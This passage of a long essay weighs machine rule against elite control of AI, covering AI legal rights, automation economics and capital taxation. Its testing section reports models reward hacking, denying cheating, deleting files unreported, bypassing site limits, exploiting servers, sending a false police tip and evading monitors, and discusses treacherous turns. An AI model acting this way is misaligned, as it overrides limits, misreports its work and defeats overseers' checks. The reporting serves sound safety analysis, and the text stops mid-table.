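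The other advantage of machines is that they may be less self-interested than rulers. A minister wants to be re-elected, a dictator fears losing power, and either may give jobs to relatives. A machine has no relatives to favour, though the company that trains it could make it favour the company. This advantage matters most if the alternative is FC's elite, because everyone else's fate would depend on the elite's character. Developers can at least test a machine before giving it power, which nobody can do with a dictator.

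Human control is not always good. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that control over oneself is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. If machines took control of the power grid and the payment network from an elite, the elite could no longer use those systems to threaten everyone else.

### Asimov's benevolent Machines

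Isaac Asimov's short story *The Evitable Conflict* (Astounding Science Fiction, June 1950) is set in 2052, when four supercomputers called the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, learns that they have been making small errors. The errors have damaged companies and prominent people linked to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Byerley suspects its members of disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit the Machines, and he wants to suppress the movement.

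The robot expert Susan Calvin tells Byerley that the errors are deliberate. The Machines must not harm humanity or allow it to come to harm, and they have concluded that humanity needs them. They therefore do a little damage to the people who threaten them, and keep it secret to avoid anger and resistance. Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost any say in its future. Calvin replies that it never had any, because economic and natural forces had always determined what people could do. The Machines manage those forces better, and because there is enough for everyone, people no longer need to fight.

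Peace and plenty would be a better record than that of most human governments. But readers know the Machines are benevolent only because Asimov wrote them that way. Byerley could see only what they did, and he misread it. If their aim had been slightly wrong, he might have seen the same unexplained losses, mainly among their critics, so he had no way to tell whether the losses were errors or deliberate.

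### Property and contracts for AI systems

Some legal scholars want to give AI systems limited rights without letting them govern. Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They start from a conflict in which people may shut down an AI system whose goals differ from theirs, so the system has a reason to disable those people first.

Suppose, with invented payoffs, that humans and AI systems each get 2 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of 2. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that the two sides could trade repeatedly. If trade raised the value of peace from 2 to 6, a side with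 a peaceful partner would get more by staying peaceful than the 4 it would get by attacking.

A side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, since it would get 1 instead of 0. Peace would also depend on people having something worth buying. A machine that was better at everything might still hire people to free its computing power for other work, but if that saved it very little, the value of peace could fall below 4 again.

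*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company for AI systems to run. It opens with a story in which a man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and works with agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection, and nobody can establish which agent was responsible.

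A proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would have a human owner and an AI manager. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every act on its behalf would need a digital certificate that identified the company. The manager could give other agents limited permissions, such as to read emails or spend up to $100. An investigator could then trace any authorised act to a person.

An A-corp that pays damages would also have less money for computing power, and AI systems can't do anything without it. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make an AI manager careful even if it doesn't care about the law. The manager would also have a reason to keep the certificate away from agents with different goals.

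Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. A-corps would partly address this concern, because each would have an identifiable owner. But the owner might be liable only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. If an A-corp with $1 million in assets did $20 million of damage that its owner could not have foreseen, the victims might recover only a twentieth of their losses. Ordinary companies can also go bankrupt without paying their victims, but they have human directors whom a court can send to prison.

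Another objection is that successful A-corps would grow rich and gradually disempower people. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. People would keep the vote and could ban A-corps from critical sectors, or let them grow only if they had a good record.

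This reply is fair about money but weaker about power, because it assumes that voters could still impose such limits on rich A-corps. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that. Voters would probably have to set the limits before A-corps became large.

### Testing how machines behave

According to FC, nobody can guess how machines in control would behave (premise D5). In 1995 no comparable machines existed to test, but researchers now routinely run AI agents through tasks and record what they do.

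They look for problems such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the job. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. The models seemed to know that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when METR asked about it.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

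Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating rates that ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

So D5 is too strong for the machines people have now. A company choosing between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash can predict much better than chance which will cheat more. The exact rates are less reliable because they depend on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Both rates are higher than Gray Swan's, but Claude still cheated far less than Grok.

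Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of models' hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each model 475 times and found cheating rates that included 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Most models would not admit afterwards that they had done anything wrong. The true cheating rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases.

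Developers can apparently reduce cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's conclusion that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, not only on how capable the model is. Training can also make models behave worse. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

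### Unintended actions on real websites

Tests can also affect the outside world by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around data restrictions, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

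Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes most of the behaviour as a kind of persistence. When Claude could not finish a task in the permitted way, it often found another way instead of stopping. For example, when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, one model found a flaw in the university's server and used it to complete the calculations.

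In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working on practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote as someone who remembered a person matching "the description", although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thought the model was probably producing example text and not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic found it only on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. The certificates that Arbel and colleagues propose could have helped the police trace the tip sooner if the agent had presented one.

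After Claude took unintended actions on US government websites, Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that the Trump administration also announced that AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with such incidents. Both responses were possible because people could still overrule the machines.

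### What would the tests miss?

Rare failures are hard to rule out. A machine that ran a country might make a million decisions a day, and even at Astra's rate of 0.8%, it would cheat on 8,000 of them. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs with no cheating, and those runs would have to resemble the decisions the machine would face.

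Testers also need to know how the machine interprets its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluation's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the evaluation and the systems were real. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. Its later search covered roughly 481 million.

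The opposite mistake, trusting a machine with bad aims, would be more dangerous. Such a machine might recognise a test and behave well until it had enough power to pursue those aims, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Suppose 10% of candidate machines have bad aims and every good one passes the test. If 90% of the bad ones fail, a machine that passes has only about a 1% chance of being bad. If all the bad ones behave well during tests, the chance is still 10%, however many tests they pass. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that some models already learn to evade monitors during training.

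Arbel and colleagues reply that many A-corps would profit from trade and so have a reason to stop any A-corp that turned against everyone else. That could help in an economy with many independent machines, but not if one machine made all the decisions or if many machines had learned the same bad goal.

A definition of cheating can stop working when a machine has full authority. AISI classes an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, but a machine that makes all the decisions sets the scope and the rules itself. It could take a neighbour's water for its own region without breaking any rule, and people could judge the action only by whether it was right. Current tests provide good evidence about machines that work for people, but much weaker evidence about how machines would act if they answered to nobody.

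### Decisions people can't question

Even if machines decided well, people might have no reason to accept their authority. The philosopher John Danaher calls rule by algorithm "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argued that public decisions need both good results and a process that people can take part in and understand, and that even accurate algorithms can undermine that process.

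Suppose a machine closes a village school after correctly assessing its falling enrolment and cost. When parents ask why, they get a score based on 4,000 variables. A council might have made a worse decision, but parents could have argued with the councillors beforehand and voted them out afterwards.

A supporter of machine rule could reply that people already accept authorities they neither elect nor understand. Few citizens understand a central bank's models, yet most accept its right to set interest rates because an elected parliament created the bank and can change its instructions. Voters could authorise a machine in the same way. The machine might also explain its decisions more patiently than an official would.

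The comparison with a central bank works only while parliament can withdraw the machine's authority. If it can't, one election binds everyone born afterwards. The promise of better explanations also depends on honesty, because an explanation that parents can follow is of little use to them if it doesn't give the real reason for the decision. AISI's finding that most models would not admit to cheating is a reason to doubt that machines would be honest.

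### The value of governing oneself

People may also value making their own decisions even when someone else would decide better. Most adults would not let their parents choose their job or spouse, however good the parents' judgement. Chin and colleagues mention a distinction by the philosopher Adam Bales that helps identify what people would lose if machines decided for them. Machines might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. People could be rich, healthy and free from threats and still be disenfranchised.

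One reply is that most people already govern very little. A single vote almost never decides a national election, and a good machine could leave people more time and money for choices that do affect their lives. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose it at one level but keep it at another. Someone with no influence over the power grid may still choose her friends, work and religion. In Asimov's story, Calvin goes further and denies that humanity ever governed itself.

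Calvin confuses being limited with being ruled. A drought may ruin a farmer's wheat, but it doesn't overrule his decision to plant it. The point about private life is stronger, and many people might gladly give up politics in return for better hospitals and a shorter working week, while others would refuse. The two groups disagree about what makes a life good, and measuring the machine's performance couldn't settle that.

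A machine could perhaps let people vote, for example on which park to build, and then do what most of them wanted. If it always predicted the result and started building the winning park before the vote, residents would get the same park, but it is less clear whether they would have chosen it. If the machine would have changed its plans after an unexpected result, residents would still have some control, so the machine would not be making all the decisions.

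### Correcting a mistaken aim

The most serious objection is that people might give the machine the wrong aim and be unable to change it. Chin and colleagues think control requires four things, one of which is the ability to set new goals. The mistake need not be obvious. In 1900, most governments denied women the vote. If those governments had built a machine to carry out their aims forever, it could have passed every test they set and still kept women from voting.

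The harm from giving a machine a mistaken aim depends on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose human decisions produce 100 units of benefit a year, a machine with the right aim produces 110, and one with a mistaken aim produces 50. Over a century, the machine with the right aim produces 1,000 units more than human decisions would, while the mistaken one produces 5,000 fewer if nobody can correct it. If people notice the mistake after ten years and go back to deciding for themselves, they lose only 500.

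| When people can correct a mistaken aim | Loss if the aim is mistaken | Highest chance of a mistake worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5,000 | 17% |
| After 50 years | 2,500 | 29% |
| After 10 years | 500 | 67% |

With these invented numbers, people who could correct the machine within ten years should be willing to try it even if its aim was more likely wrong than right. People who could never correct it should refuse unless they were at least 83% sure the aim was right. The example counts only total benefit, so it leaves out anyone who dies because of the mistake.

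Defenders of machine rule can answer that a well-designed machine would follow people's values as they changed. That would have helped in 1900 if the machine had considered the women who wanted the vote as well as the governments that refused it. But the machine could also misread a change in values, or treat the people demanding change as a danger, as Asimov's Machines did even though they were benevolent.

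People have often been unable to correct human rulers too. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for decades, and the country moved to democracy only after his death in 1975. But dictators eventually die, while engineers or other machines can keep moving software to new hardware, so people living under a machine with a mistaken aim could not count on outliving it.

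## If people keep control, who owns the output of the machines?

People who refuse to take that risk can keep control of the machines, but then they face FC's elite argument. Its premise E3 is that most people become "superfluous" once human work is unnecessary. "Superfluous" could mean that nobody would pay them to work, or only that production would continue if they stopped. In a recent economic model, people keep earning wages long after their work is no longer needed, but nearly all the income goes to the machines' owners.

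### What a worker earns when machines can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, defines AGI as knowing how to do every valuable kind of work with a finite amount of compute. Compute here means computing capacity plus any energy the work takes. He also assumes compute grows without limit.

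People and machines can both do a given job, so the amount of it that gets done is

*X = L + Q ÷ α*

where *L* is hours of human work, *Q* is the compute used on the job, and *α* is the compute it takes to replace one human hour. If replacing an hour of bookkeeping takes 2 units of compute, then 10 hours from a bookkeeper and 6 units of compute produce 13 hours' worth of bookkeeping.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless more of that work is done or its price rises forever. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. He proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people ran power stations, the economy would have more and more of everything except electricity,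 and the gain from using compute there would keep rising until somebody used it. People may still work alongside the machines and keep some supplementary work to themselves.

Restrepo's result shows why people can't count on comparative advantage to keep essential jobs for them. Economists often answer fears about automation with this principle, which says that two trading partners can both gain from specialising even if one is better at everything. But the supply of human hours is fixed while compute keeps growing, so machines end up producing everything essential, including whatever people are relatively best at.

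From then on, compute and human work simply add together. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is

*Y = A × (Q + H)*

where *Q* is now the whole economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. (Supplementary work that machines leave to people adds a term that does not grow with compute.)

An employer won't pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could replace her, so her wage settles at that cost. If a unit of compute produces $1 of output and replacing an hour of nursing takes 40 units, a nurse earns $40 an hour. If replacing an hour of bookkeeping takes 2 units, a bookkeeper earns $2 an hour, unless he can do other work that saves more compute. In this model, better software does not necessarily lower wages. If it halves the compute needed for every job, each unit produces twice as much and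 wages stay the same. If it halves the compute needed for bookkeeping alone, the bookkeeper's wage falls by about half.

Labour's share of income is *H ÷ (Q + H)*. Suppose human work is worth 100 units of output and compute grows:

| Output from compute | Output from people | Total | Labour's share | Output lost if half of all workers quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
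| 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

Wages are the same in every row. If compute doubled each year, the economy would go from the top row to the bottom in less than seven years without a pay cut. But a general strike would halve output at the start and reduce it by 1% at the end. E3 is therefore right that human work could become unnecessary. But people in this model still produce as much as they earn, so it doesn't follow that they would be a "useless burden".

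How soon this could happen depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain, today's computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people, and compute would have to double at least 16 times to replace 8 billion. Many jobs probably need less compute than that, since Anthropic's internal platform alone has 30,000 agents.

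### Who could still lose

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less after AGI than they did before it. If some of them moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they used to, so in a competitive market their total pay outside the zone must be at least as high.

This applies only to the total, and individual workers could do much worse. If software limits automation, the wage for a skill drops suddenly when machines learn the last task that only people with that skill could do. If a shortage of compute limits it, wages change gradually and workers have time to move to other work.

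In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian (2025) think the benefit to workers is much less certain. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no compute, but workers today already use computers. Even if they were guaranteed to earn at least as much as they would without computers, they could still earn less than they do now. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job, and that the owners of AI companies could become powerful enough to pay workers less than they contribute.

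They also doubt that compute will grow forever. Scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth, and the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Better algorithms have made up for much of this. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But if compute did stop growing, labour's share of income would stop falling. If it stopped at the middle row of the table, workers would receive 10% of income indefinitely.

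Restrepo's zone without AI also needs land and energy, which the rest of the economy might want. If a data-centre company will pay $5,000 a year for an acre that earns a farmer $500, a farmer who owns the acre gets richer, but one who rents it has to leave. Restrepo replies that total income from wages and land would still rise, and that people own the land. But tenant farmers don't own the land they work, so the higher rent would go to their landlords.

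The roboticist Hans Moravec made a harsher forecast, which Joy quoted in 2000 alongside FC's passage. When a land bridge joined North and South America, placental mammals from the north wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected robots to do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". People would be a burden in E3's sense, because the resources that kept them alive would be worth more to someone else. Moravec saw some "breathing room" because governments collect taxes, which could support people "in high style", perhaps for a long time.

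Another of Moravec's ideas is more encouraging for workers. He observed that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, take machines far more computing than mathematics does. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this to Restrepo's equations. If some essential physical work could never be automated and always received 30% of income, people's wages would rise with output however much compute there was, and the economy would still need their work.

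Even if some work is very hard to automate, the labour share can still fall to zero. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes 10 million times as much compute as mental work, but compute grows by 22% a year and catches up in about 92 years. Bara's table gives a labour share of zero by year 100. Restrepo's formula gives about 17% at that point, because machines would only just have overtaken people, but the share would keep falling. It would eventually reach zero unless there were a job that machines could never do or a limit on compute.

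### Why inequality could stop correcting itself

When most income comes from owning machines, it matters a great deal who owns them. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated hammers, the return on hammers fell and the wages of people who could use them rose. This has kept the share of income that goes to capital between about 20% and 40% in rich countries.

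Robots that can do any job remove this brake. An extra robot doesn't need a worker, so an owner can keep adding robots without pushing up wages or sharply reducing the return. Poorer families also lose the chance they had in the past to catch up by working. A family that starts 100 times richer than its neighbours and earns 10% a year on its wealth while they earn 8% will be about 250 times richer after 50 years if everyone reinvests everything.

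Trammell and Patel expect large investors to earn higher returns than small ones because many of the fastest-growing companies are private, and only large investors can buy into them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Ownership is also very unequal already, with the richest 1% of Americans holding 54% of households' public stock and the poorest half holding 1%.

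If people in the 10,000-unit economy owned its compute in those proportions and earned equal wages, the poorest half would receive about 149 units, nearly three times what they would get in the 200-unit economy. The average person in the top 1% would receive about 1,800 times as much as the average person in the bottom half.

In a milder version, inequality stops growing but never shrinks. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, everyone has equally good AI investment advice and earns the same return, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was on the day machines took over the work. The two versions differ on whether small savers can get into the best investments and whether the rich keep saving more.

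Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They admit that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would then come from saving. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, since people seem to care less about what they leave their heirs than about what they spend themselves.

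### Three replies

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that capital would not keep growing forever. He says labour's share of income approaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital grows without limit. In Restrepo's model, people still earn a wage even when machines are perfect substitutes, so labour's share approaches zero only if capital grows without limit. Investors will add machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware replaces it. If it loses 30% a year and savers want 3% for waiting, each new machine has to return 33%. Capital stops growing once new machines return less than that, perhaps when its owners receive 70% or 80% of all income.

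That would still be a huge change, but the difference between 80% and 99% matters for E3. In the additive economy, a general strike would cut output by a fifth at 80% and by a hundredth at 99%.

Albrecht also denies that capital owners would end up paying a capital tax. Suppose savers insist on 4% after tax. With a 50% tax, machines have to earn 8% before tax, so nobody builds the ones that would have earned between 4% and 8%. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. A worldwide tax doesn't solve this, because savers can still spend their money instead of investing it.

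This is a strong objection while most people live on wages, but it weakens as labour's share of income falls. In the 10,000-unit economy, a 5% tax on the income from compute would raise 495 units if nobody changed their behaviour. Even if the tax shrank compute by a fifth, it would still raise 396, about four times everyone's wages combined. Sharing this revenue equally would leave people without capital better off even if their wages disappeared.

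Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that people want some things from each other that machines can't replace. His article *AI and the Human Condition* points out that 81% of working Americans were in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% were two centuries later, when most of the rest had jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson expects people to keep paying for art, company and podcasts because humans made them. Trammell and Patel answer that their argument holds even if some jobs remain, as long as people will accept a machine-made alternative and don't shift their spending to the human version as machine-made goods become plentiful.

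Labour's share of income therefore depends on how much of their income rich people would spend on other people's work. If they always spent a quarter, labour's share could not fall below 25%. Nobody knows how much they would spend, and the jobs might resemble FC's picture of people shining each other's shoes. Ben Thompson also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had everything they wanted, and he doubts that the property laws of 2025 would survive such a change.

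Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, goes furthest in *Dos Capital* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but argues that they also assume, without saying so, that people remain the main owners of capital, that the law protects property on any scale, and that a human government can make the owners pay tax. He finds all of these implausible in a world where machines outperform people at everything. Inequality itself doesn't trouble him, and he would happily become a thousand times richer while somebody else owned a galaxy. He worries more that great wealth turns into power.

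Mowshowitz's objection is the most damaging because it applies to the proposed tax as well as the forecast. If he is right, there may be few human owners left to tax. Albrecht and Ben Thompson instead dispute how unequal the human owners would be.

### Would owning shares protect people?

In the blog post *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues against relying on ownership of the machines to protect people's power. Even if humanity begins with all the capital and everything stays peaceful, he expects people to lose most of their economic power, as landowning aristocrats did in the industrial revolution.

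Wealth in a new economy takes new forms, such as factories in the past and AI systems in the future, so owning the old forms helps little. People can't easily buy a share of everything either, because much of the growth comes from young companies that no index fund includes. Investors also can't tell in advance how much a new venture will earn, so they never capture all the gains.

Whatever investors fail to capture builds up somewhere else. If human owners' share of all capital shrinks by 1% in each round of investment, with the difference going to independent AI systems, people own half of all capital after 69 rounds. If their share halves each round, they own less than 1% after seven. Millidge thinks the share that goes to newcomers today is probably above half, and that rounds get shorter as growth speeds up.

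His last reason is that people might lose control of the economy well before they lose ownership of it. Managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and shareholders with money in hundreds of companies have little reason to study any one of them. If AI systems ran the companies, the gap would be wider, and shareholders could end up owning companies without controlling them, like the pension funds that own the power grid.

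One good objection from readers of Millidge's later repost on the forum LessWrong was that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average counts only the families who survived revolution and land reform. Either way, the heirs' wealth is evidence about comfort more than power, and Millidge himself expects people to live better than they do now.

The other objection is more serious, and matches Davidson's point that AI systems that did what their owners wanted would invest on the owners' behalf, whereas the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were working for themselves. In Millidge's arithmetic, the human share of capital shrinks only if AI systems keep what they earn. Current law doesn't let them own anything, but that could change, and a system might hold resources in practice without legal title. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's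 essay, Kulveit sided with Millidge and expected the human share to fall to roughly zero.

So if the machines are loyal and the courts still work, shares would provide an income. But a person with $50,000 in an index fund would have no more say over the payment network than she has now.

### Taxes and public funds

Governments have to solve a related problem much sooner, because many of them depend heavily on taxing wages. The invented economy shows what happens to different sources of revenue as compute grows, if nobody changes their behaviour to avoid tax:

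| Source of public revenue | When total output is 200 | When total output is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% tax on wages | 30 | 30 |
| 5% tax on income from compute | 5 | 495 |
| 10% tax on AI use, if consumers directly buy a tenth of it | 1 | 99 |
| Public fund that owns 5% of the compute | 5 | 495 |

Wage tax revenue falls from 15% of output to 0.3%. A government that kept relying on it would have almost no money to spend, even though the country would be very rich.

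A tax on capital raises a lot of money if the capital stays in the country. Robot factories don't need to be near skilled workers, so their owners can build the next one wherever taxes are lowest. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she puts all her new investment in the other country, and capital earns 5% a year, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes one year.

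Large countries can pressure tax havens today. In 2010, for example, the United States used the threat of a 30% tax on payments to make Swiss banks report American account holders. But a haven full of robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it, so those countries would need to agree on a tax before that happened.

Land is attractive to tax because it can't move. But only about 5% of world income goes to the owners of natural resources, and a tax can't take more than that without making the resources worthless to own. The low figure also suggests that Moravec's bidding war has not begun. If it began, land would become much more valuable and a land tax could raise much more, which is roughly the protection he had in mind.

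Another option is a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that this would not discourage saving. They still prefer to tax capital because they want to spread ownership, and the power that comes with it, as well as income.

American politicians have concentrated on taxes that are easier to collect. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options from fees for the water data centres use to public ownership. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes two proposals to tax data centres' revenue, one from Senator Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the committee responsible for taxes, and one from Senator Ruben Gallego. Wyden's proposal leaves the rate open, while Gallego's would set it at 10%.

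Even a low tax on revenue can take a large share of profit. If a data centre has $100 million in revenue and $10 million in profit, a 3% revenue tax takes 30% of the profit before any other tax. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that even a low single-digit rate could push total taxes above 100% of profits in some parts of the country. A data centre taxed that heavily will close or move, and then stop paying the tax. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes most such taxes, but the arithmetic is a good reason to tax profits instead.

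A token tax is a tax on the use of AI. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to the bill. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens, using a standard estimate if they couldn't verify it and inspecting the model's workings as a last resort. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, even if the model ran on computers abroad. This would help countries with many users but no large AI companies.

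The proposal has a large gap because Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An accounting firm that replaced its staff with AI agents would pay nothing on their tokens. They present token taxes as a way to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but this exemption preserves the firm's incentive to replace its staff. They also list people who run models on their own computers as an unsolved problem. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* on an American proposal to spend token tax revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment. In effect, the government would pay for work that people can still do.

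A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens. Restrepo similarly proposes treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Under a plan by OpenAI's Sam Altman, six large technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI itself, would each give the US government a 5% stake. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value the stakes at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and their price rose 10% a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade. That is roughly $400 a year for each American until the shares run out.

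Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50% stake. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a newsletter piece opposing such funds, estimates that stake at $7 trillion. Hill and Menke consider both plans too small and argue for a permanent fund that spends only its returns. Norway has such a fund, worth $2.2 trillion. It serves a population less than 2% the size of America's and contributes more to the national budget than the country's oil does.

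These sums look small partly because they are based on today's share prices. A fund pays more if AI replaces more workers and the companies' profits grow, so it works as a kind of insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares lose value, but people still have their jobs. The main weakness is that the fund might hold the wrong companies. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who shipped goods on them, not to railway owners. A fund that held only AI developers could likewise miss most of the new wealth. To avoid the aristocrats' mistake, it would need shares across the economy and a steady supply of shares in new companies.

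Some companies are volunteering shares. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want the state as a shareholder partly to protect themselves against regulation. This suspicion is reasonable, because a government with $7 trillion in AI shares would lose $700 billion if a new safety law cut their value by a tenth.

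Countries without large AI companies of their own have no shares to ask for. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has told two ministries to study a fund modelled on Sanders's proposal, but Lowyat.NET reports that the government hasn't explained how it would pay for one. Malaysia could buy shares on the open market, but it would have to find the money first, and the shares might become more expensive the longer it waited.

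Even a well-funded dividend, like the state support that Kulveit and colleagues describe, would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed their work.

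## Could those in control rule without the consent of everyone else?

FC thought in 1995 that a tiny elite already controlled the large machine systems. According to the elite argument, better techniques will give the elite more control over everyone else (E2), and the elite will no longer need them once human work ends (E3). But rulers need more from people than their work in the economy. A government that got all its revenue from machines would still need somebody to collect it, enforce the law and protect the rulers. As long as people do these jobs, they can refuse to do them.

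### Why rulers have needed other people

Dictators rely on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and these supporters can desert or overthrow them, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

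Kulveit and colleagues apply the same idea to whole populations. They follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for taxes, labour and military service. Governments had a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed a motivated army. Even tax collection depends mostly on people paying without the police having to make them.

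A ruler can stop depending on soldiers' obedience well before machines replace all of them. Suppose a ruler has a force of 100,000 soldiers and machines, and needs 60,000 of them to put down an uprising. The machines always obey, and soldiers who refuse an order stay in their barracks. Once the force includes 60,000 machines, the ruler can put down the uprising even if every soldier refuses.

| Soldiers | Machines | Share of soldiers who must refuse to stop the ruler |
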